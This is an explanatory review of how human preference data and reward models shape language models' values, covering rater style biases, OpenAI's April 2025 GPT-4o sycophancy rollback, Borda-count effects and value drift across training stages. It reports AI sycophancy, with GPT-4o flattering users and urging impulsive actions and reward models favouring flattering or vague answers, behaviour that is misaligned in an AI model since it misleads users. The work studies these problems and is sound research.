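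Raters' choices depend heavily on style. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points. Raters also differ most on this feature, and an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The datasets often conflict on values. HH-RLHF's raters marked answers down by 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on answers from competing models, voters marked answers down by 31 points for refusing a request, and the winning answer is often unsafe.

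A reward model learns this from the votes. When Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena votes, it identified the safe answer in a standard test only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples with the strongest refusal feature, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

PRISM's results bear on the immigration question. Its participants favoured a neutral, non-partisan tone (+9 points) and disliked definitive opinions (−8), but they disliked refusals to express any opinion even more (−14). The "neutral" label in Bhatia and colleagues' stance test covers both balanced answers and refusals, which these participants judged in opposite ways.

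### When a choice departs from the chooser's values

A strong pattern in raters' choices doesn't always reflect their values. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. Yet 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation. After looking at the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. The raters were penalising digressions, but a reward model could learn to penalise environmental concern itself, even in answers to questions where it is relevant.

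What people say they value in an answer is also a poor guide to which answers they choose. Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants about which qualities were important to them, then used the same list to ask why they had chosen a particular answer. The reasons correlated only weakly with what the participants had earlier called important. People may not apply their principles to concrete cases, although Kirk and colleagues also mention the topics, the models and the task design as possible causes.

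In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions without having an opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most here. For 18.6% of prompts in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a label may depend on what happens during the rating session as well as on who the rater is.

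The 18.6% figure shows that the verdicts are fragile, but it doesn't prove that the smaller group's verdicts are right. A rater who wavers on a hard question may be ambivalent, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns against treating disagreement as mere error when people may interpret a question differently or hold different values. Removing inconsistent raters could remove those views too.

Flattery is the best-known case in which raters' choices differ from their considered values. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. Related tendencies appear in two preference datasets. Optimistic answers that leave out criticism gain 12 points in Community Alignment, and answers that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 in HH-RLHF. Neither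 tendency is flattery in itself, but a model that learned both would be much closer to telling users what they hope to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

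The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One of the changes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

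This can happen without anyone's preferences changing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Once the thumbs signal's weight passes one third, preference training pushes towards flattery.

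OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. No evaluation that counted towards the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

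By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have encouraged flattery. If he was right, training may not have been the only cause.

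In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to consider a trial phase with volunteers.

### Whether the fault lies in people's values

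One can argue that the model flattered users because of how OpenAI collected and weighted the feedback, not because people want flattery and a model trained on their choices will supply it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the update clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. So OpenAI wasn't aiming for flattery. Many users evidently didn't want it either, since VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints before the rollback.

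A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply when they read it. It can't show whether the advice turned out well, or whether the user would still want a model that praised everything. Participants in PRISM, who were asked about models in general, put factuality near the top of their priorities. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also been trained on human feedback, but with a different mix of signals and, according to OpenAI, more balanced results.

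This evidence partly supports the reply. It suggests that human feedback as such was unlikely to be to blame, but the preference for agreement was real. The people in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. How much that preference affects the model depends on how the feedback is weighted. The thumbs signal's contribution is still uncertain, because neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a training run that left out only that signal. A more direct test would have the same people judge the same answers immediately and again after seeing how the advice worked out.

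### Whose opinions finished assistants express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some of the models trained on human feedback leaned left.

Zhang and colleagues made a more recent and broader measurement, using free text instead of multiple-choice answers. They gave 21 models the same everyday requests as the people in their survey. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more secular-rational or more traditional than the balanced answer that participants had seen, and did the same for self-expression and survival. GPT-4o was 80% to 91% accurate, depending on language and dimension, on answers that the researchers had written and labelled.

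In English, nearly all the models fell in the same quadrant, secular-rational and self-expressive, while people were spread around the middle. Zhang and colleagues report that the models match only 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension, even if no model was particularly close to that person.

The main analysis also excludes every case where a participant picked Llama's default answer. It therefore shows which way people lean when they choose one of the specially written answers, but not how many would have been content with the default. This could make the gap between models and people look larger than it would seem to users in practice.

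The comparison is with the general public rather than the raters who trained these models, so it doesn't measure the transmission gap. The lean might come from those raters. It might also come from pretraining, in which case raters who never saw the alternatives couldn't have corrected it. The lean also depends on the language of the conversation. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

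## How a reward model turns choices into one standard

Raters disagree and rarely record their reasons, but a reward model trained on their choices gives every answer a single score. Training resolves the disagreements by a rule that nobody chose, and it raises the score for whatever features the preferred answers tend to share, even if raters preferred those answers for other reasons. On questions that the data barely cover, the score depends on the language model the developers started from. So the learned standard can differ from the raters' standards even if every rater followed their own values exactly.

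### Ranking by total wins

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters work from one set of scores and deviate from it at random, but developers can still fit it to raters who hold quite different rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of comparisons they win against the others.

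The reasoning is short. Take a fixed set of answers to one prompt, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who choose a over b. The loss for this pair is

−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

Its derivative with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences sum to zero over all the other answers b:

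Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b).

The fitted model can therefore be wrong about individual pairs, but it must match each answer's total wins. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself, makes the left side the sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over *all* the answers c, including a. This sum is an increasing function of r(a), and the function is the same for every answer, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher score.

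Suppose raters see three answers to the immigration question. Answer A defends immigration, B sets out both sides and C argues for restricting it. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

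B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Solving the equations numerically with C's score set to 0 gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These scores imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. If preference training then reached its exact solution at β = 0.1, a model that initially gave A and B equally often would give B about 21 times as often as A.

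This outcome may be defensible, since 40% of the raters put A last and nobody puts B last. It seems harder to justify that the order of A and B depends on C, which loses to both. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and score about 0.41 higher. Since the candidate answers usually come from a model, that model's habits can affect which raters' preference prevails when they disagree. Adding enough extra comparisons of A against B would also move A back into the lead.

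Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is also open to tactical voting. In the example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a third of them did so, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

The theorem assumes an idealised reward model that can give any score to any answer and has unlimited comparisons of every pair. Most real datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts. These datasets don't provide exact totals like those in the table, but training on them probably still favours broadly acceptable answers.

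### What choices can't show about strength of preference

The scores don't always track how much each answer is worth to people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

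More data wouldn't help. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the raters value answer B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the raters choose A and half choose B. An algorithm given only these choices has to treat the two populations alike, so it will fail to rank the answers by average value in at least one of them.

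If raters differ from the average only through noise of the same kind for every answer, the problem goes away, and ranking by wins agrees with ranking by average value. Disagreements about values are rarely like that, because some answers matter a great deal to a few people while others matter slightly to everyone. Average value isn't a perfect target either, because it can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

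### Modelling the disagreement

One remedy is to learn the pairwise shares p(a, b) and choose the voting rule afterwards. Majority rule, for instance, would pick A in the example, because A beats each of the others. But majority rule doesn't always give a ranking, because in other cases the majorities can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible values for each answer. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater chooses a over b is

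Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something the data don't record, such as who the rater was. Another version spreads the probability over ten fixed levels of value.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Reward models could initially infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe response and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often the harmful one scored higher. For the "cautious" rows in the table, they scored each response at the 1st percentile of its range.

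| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that modelled the distribution did worse than the standard reward model until the researchers added the cautious scoring. The best result improved on the standard model by only about 22 of the 187 pairs. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels got the rate down to 3.7%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The results also depend on relabelling by GPT-3.5, which agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard.

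Scoring answers cautiously is itself a value judgement, and it suits jailbreaks better than politics. A reward model that scores answers near the bottom of their range gives lower scores to any answer that raters disagree about. On the immigration question it would probably favour B over A again, however large A's majority was. The impossibility proof also still applies, because the method learns only from choices. The formula also treats the values of two answers as independent, although a rater's opinion of A is strong evidence of their opinion of C.

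### Which features get the credit

Even when raters agree completely, a second problem remains, because a label shows which answer the raters preferred but not why. If helpful answers also tend to be well written, a reward model can predict the choices by scoring helpfulness, eloquence or some mixture of the two.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, tried to measure the mixture. They compared two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, the two that the dataset was meant to teach. The researchers then regressed the rewards on the features, with a separate baseline for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its *feature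 imprint*, estimates how much the reward rises when a text has that feature and the others stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where rewards run from about −8.5 to 6.2, and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model therefore learned the intended standard, but it still gave eloquent responses higher rewards.

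Revel and colleagues also report *alignment resistance*, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It was 43% for the earlier reward model, trained without HH-RLHF, and still 26% for the later one, trained with it. In 8% of the pairs, the earlier model scored the raters' choice higher but the later one didn't.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for this. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that agrees with single human choices 74% of the time matches them roughly as often as another person would. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Where it labelled one response as better, its label matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues interpret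 this as evidence that many of the human labels are noisy. It could also mean that language models share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the raters'. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that other labelling models assign some of the features differently.

Regression also can't fully separate features that usually occur together, so Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of the reward model reversing its ranking of a pair were 12–13% higher when the rewriting made the chosen answer less positive or the rejected answer more positive. The effect is small, but it shows that tone alone can change the ranking.

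### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it had more of the feature, and then had GPT-4o rewrite the result to reverse the change. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of the first rewrite and the original, keeps GPT-4o's own style from affecting the outcome. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then ran the same pairs through four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and through three commercial models acting as judges.

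Averaged over the features, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims and supports none of them, and the reward models often scored it above a specific answer that people liked better. The models and the people both strongly favoured answers formatted as lists, so the models' high scores for lists matched what these people wanted.

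The reward models chose the flattering version about half the time, as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40% of the individual pairs. Two judges choosing at random would also each pick flattery half the time and would disagree on 50% of the pairs, so the similar overall rates are little evidence that the models and people agree on when agreeing with a user is appropriate. The three commercial models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Developers who use models like these to label preference data could teach flattery that human raters would not have rewarded.

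Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data to find where the reward models' habits came from. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight patterns like these into strong preferences.

Part of the contrast comes from the counting method, though. Under Bradley–Terry, a 54.4% lean towards jargon corresponds to a reward bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Other differences between the answers will often outweigh that bonus in an ordinary pair, but when a test pair differs only in jargon, the answer with more of it always scores higher, however small the bonus. The bonus's effect on a trained model depends on β. At β = 1 it multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by only 1.2, but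 at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by nearly six, which is one way training can over-optimise a reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, including drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a standard benchmark barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been overrating either feature, so the new examples led them to underrate both.

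That result suggests a limit to the approach. A developer first has to know which features people overrate and by how much, and this can't be learned from the preference data. It is fairly clear for jargon but much less clear for features such as optimism or caution, which may be a habit of style in one answer and a considered position in another.

### Leanings that come from the base model

A reward model also starts out with the leanings of the language model it was built from. Christian and colleagues studied this in ten leading public reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma 2. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom",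 even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To see if this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers "agency", meaning the pursuit of individual goals (success, skills, capability), and "communion", meaning relationships with others (love, friends, family).

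On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect what the words mean. The differences were of medium size, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. In a comparison over the tokens that both vocabularies share, both groups' ten best answers still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 against 2.3 for the Llama-based models and 5 against 0 for the Gemma-based models.

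The results from the second dictionary were less consistent. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question was about the worst thing in the world. A reward model that scores "obedience" highly as an answer to both questions may be scoring the word itself highly, regardless of whether the question asks for something good or bad. The evidence for inherited values is therefore strongest for agency, communion and care.

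The split was present before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each word as an answer, and found the same split in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

### The reward that separates two language models

Christian and colleagues confirmed this with a second method, which borrows DPO's formula for the reward as a log ratio of two models' probabilities. The formula doesn't require that one model came from the other, so it can be used to find the reward that would turn any language model into any other. They used it to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

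The raw ratio has a practical flaw. A nonsense token whose probability is 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other gets a log ratio of 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 30% gets only 1.1, although it is the one that users would notice. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The word now scores 0.22, and the nonsense token scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

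The measure ranked "Freedom" first out of more than 85,000 tokens for the pair Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, in sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with size, so larger models evidently don't converge on the same answer, at least to this one question.

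### Whether more preference data removes the difference

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained.

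Training on different amounts of data from another collection showed that more data helps reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. It mattered little which of the two collections the pairs came from.

The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not shrink during training on Skywork. If anything, it grew, and it remained after about 100,000 pairs from the other collection. Two public reward models built on Llama and Gemma also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

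A likely explanation is that preference data seldom bear on these words. The loss constrains score differences only for the pairs that raters compared, and hardly any rater has had to choose between "Freedom" and "Love". For everything else, the scores follow from how the base model already represents language. If this is right, 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold for shifting values. A few thousand comparisons aimed at a particular value might shift it even if a million comparisons about code and recipes did not.

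If the reward model and the reference model come from the same base model, the base model's leanings affect training through both the reward and the KL penalty. Lowering β, the penalty's weight, reduces their influence through the penalty but not through the reward.

It is unclear how much of this a user would notice. Most of the evidence is one-word answers to a peculiar question, though Christian and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same tendencies in longer answers. The reward models they trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and they infer the effect on assistants from the top-scoring words, without training an assistant on the rewards. A Llama-based reward model that scores "Freedom" highly might still score two essays on immigration exactly as a Gemma-based one does.

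### Whose opinions reward models favour

Survey questions come closer to that kind of issue. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score every answer option for questions from OpinionQA and PRISM, then converted each score r into a share with the formula exp(r)/Σ exp(r). The shares could be compared with those of 60 demographic groups in each dataset, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

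How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the best one reached 0.930 and the worst 0.732. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also did well on people earning under $30,000 a year, and worse on some religious groups and on people with more extreme political views.

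This seems inconsistent with the finding by Santurkar and colleagues that some assistants trained on human feedback lean left. The method may explain some of the difference. Suppose a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 higher than "no", which converts to shares of 55% and 45%. One group says yes 48% of the time and another 90% of the time. The reward model counts as much closer to the first group, even though it ranks the two answers as the second group does and preference training would still push towards "yes". If a model's scores are close together, it will seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided, and people with firm ideologies will seem poorly represented.

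The results on stereotypes don't depend on this conversion, because Elle looked only at which option scored highest. In one test, the options for each question were a stereotyped answer, an answer that went against the stereotype, and "unknown". Two of the reward models tended towards the stereotyped answer and two others towards "unknown". All of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

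Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of the group whose views they should reflect. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's views better without the description. A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt to make one reward model reflect the views of many different groups. But Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

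It is hard to say where such group differences come from. *SEAL* and the work on base models suggest two possible sources besides the raters' own biases, and telling them apart would require knowing who the raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, notes that most reward datasets include little information about who labelled them.

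## Which training stage sets a model's values

A reward model's learned standard affects users only if preference training moves the language model towards it. Before that training starts, the language model already has leanings from pretraining and SFT, and researchers disagree about how much these leanings change afterwards. In some experiments SFT sets a model's values and later stages barely change them, while in others preference training changes them substantially.

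### Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, each on one of two public datasets. The WildChat data had 255,751 examples from real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. The Alpaca data had 46,801 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach views on immigration.

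The models picked up views anyway. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the supportive share by 0.15. The WildChat shift had a drift time of 0.09, meaning it was nearly complete 9% of the way through training. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 9% is roughly the first checkpoint after the start. The model had processed about 64,000 examples by then, and the shift may have come well before that.

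To check whether the datasets leaned this way, Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the examples closest in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of each. Of the retrieved examples, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. The models had moved towards the mix of stances in their training data, and the pattern held on other topics too. Most of the neutral WildChat examples they examined were refusals, so a model trained on them probably learned in part to decline such questions.

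Some of the change from a base model may have little to do with values. A base model's rambling response is labeled "neutral" if it takes no side, so learning to answer the question can by itself raise measured support or opposition.

### Preference training on standard datasets

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Each dataset provided about 61,000 pairs. They conclude that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift". The table shows the change in support after training on UltraFeedback.

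| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes are larger than "minimal" suggests. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 increase from SFT on Alpaca that was counted as evidence that SFT matters. With 50 questions per topic, sampling error on a single share can be as large as 0.14 either way, so a change of 0.05 means little, but one of 0.27 is hard to dismiss. DPO's small numbers are also a bit misleading, because it cut the neutral share by 0.12 on immigration and 0.10 on climate change, and nearly all of that went to opposition.

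The share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases. If many of the neutral answers after training on WildChat were refusals, a model that simply refused less often would show the same drop without any new opinion about abortion or the climate.

SFT also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times larger than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for PPO and SimPO. These are recommended settings, so the comparison fairly reflects ordinary practice, but it is weaker evidence that preference training can't change values as much as SFT does.

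### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers express much the same values. They measure the gap as the Euclidean distance between the two answers' stance distributions. If one answer counts as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral, and the other as 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.14. The maximum is √2, or about 1.41, when one answer fully supports a topic and the other fully opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap. The two answers usually differed in length, tone or style, as the audits of preference data also found.

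Suppose both answers in a pair defend immigration, but one is better organised. Training makes the organised answer more likely and the other less likely, which doesn't necessarily change the total probability that the model defends immigration. Stance doesn't help the reward model predict the raters' choices, so the reward model gives almost no reward for stance itself.

The effect depends on direction as well as distance. If half the pairs favoured support and half favoured opposition, the average distance would be large, but their effects would cancel. A small but consistent preference can still have a large effect. At the penalty weight of 0.05 that Bhatia and colleagues used for PPO, a reward bonus of 0.1 for supporting climate action would multiply the odds of support by exp(2), or 7.4, if training reached its exact solution.

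### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. They selected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each prompt, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer that supported a given value and one that opposed it. They labeled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the dataset and swapped the labels in the other.

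The table shows how much the chosen stance gained in Llama-3-3B, after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

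DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 on UltraFeedback and by 0.53 on this dataset, which is strong evidence that the data had been the limiting factor.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Their main example is a model trained to oppose immigration. The main text of the paper describes the shift of 0.46 as a change in support, but the full results list it as a rise in opposition, with support down by 0.06 and neutral answers down by 0.40. Training therefore moved the model in the intended direction, mostly by reducing neutral answers.

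"Partway" doesn't fit the other topics well. On abortion, the neutral share fell by 0.86 when the data favoured support, so it started at 0.86 or higher. Opposition therefore started at 0.14 or lower, and it ended at 0.90 or higher in the oppose version. Across all 11 topics, the chosen stance gained an average of 0.49 in the oppose version and 0.42 in the support version. Qwen3-4B fits the description much better, with average gains of 0.23 in the oppose version and 0.44 in the support version. So the asymmetry seems to depend on the model and the topic.

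The large drop in neutral answers is also striking, because the researchers had asked for answers that took a side, so the data never penalised neutral ones. DPO only compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so its effect on other kinds of answer depends on how the model generalises.

The results for two topics probably reflect a fault in the measurement. When the data opposed racism, opposition to racism rose by 0.15, but support for it rose by 0.18. When the data favoured traditional family structures, which Bhatia and colleagues classed as "oppose", both stances again rose by similar amounts. Qwen2.5 had received a definition of each side, but GPT-4o, which judged the answers, was given only the topic, "family and relationship values", so it could easily have counted praise of traditional marriage as support.

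### What the reference model explains

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the algorithms mainly to whether and how each uses a reference model. PPO penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. DPO, they say, makes the strongest updates when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely. SimPO has no reference model, but they argue that it stops adjusting the model once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

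The exact solution of the penalised objective supports part of the argument about DPO. Training multiplies the odds of an answer, so a rare answer can gain a lot and still be a minority. The same factor of 20 raises a stance from 40% to 93%, but from 4% to only 45%. DPO's updates don't start out weaker for unlikely answers, either. The loss weights each pair by σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), where r is β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The two models are identical at the start, so every r is zero and every pair has a weight of ½.

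The explanation works less well for PPO. Its penalty weight was 0.05 and DPO's was 0.1, so under the objective they share, PPO should have been freer to move the model. It did move models that had been through SFT on Alpaca. Training them on the oppose version raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy, and PPO had a larger effect than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics. (The full results list identical magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B here, so at least one set must be wrong.) One possible reason the starting model matters is that PPO learns only from answers the model itself writes, so it has few opposing answers to reward when the model nearly always stays neutral.

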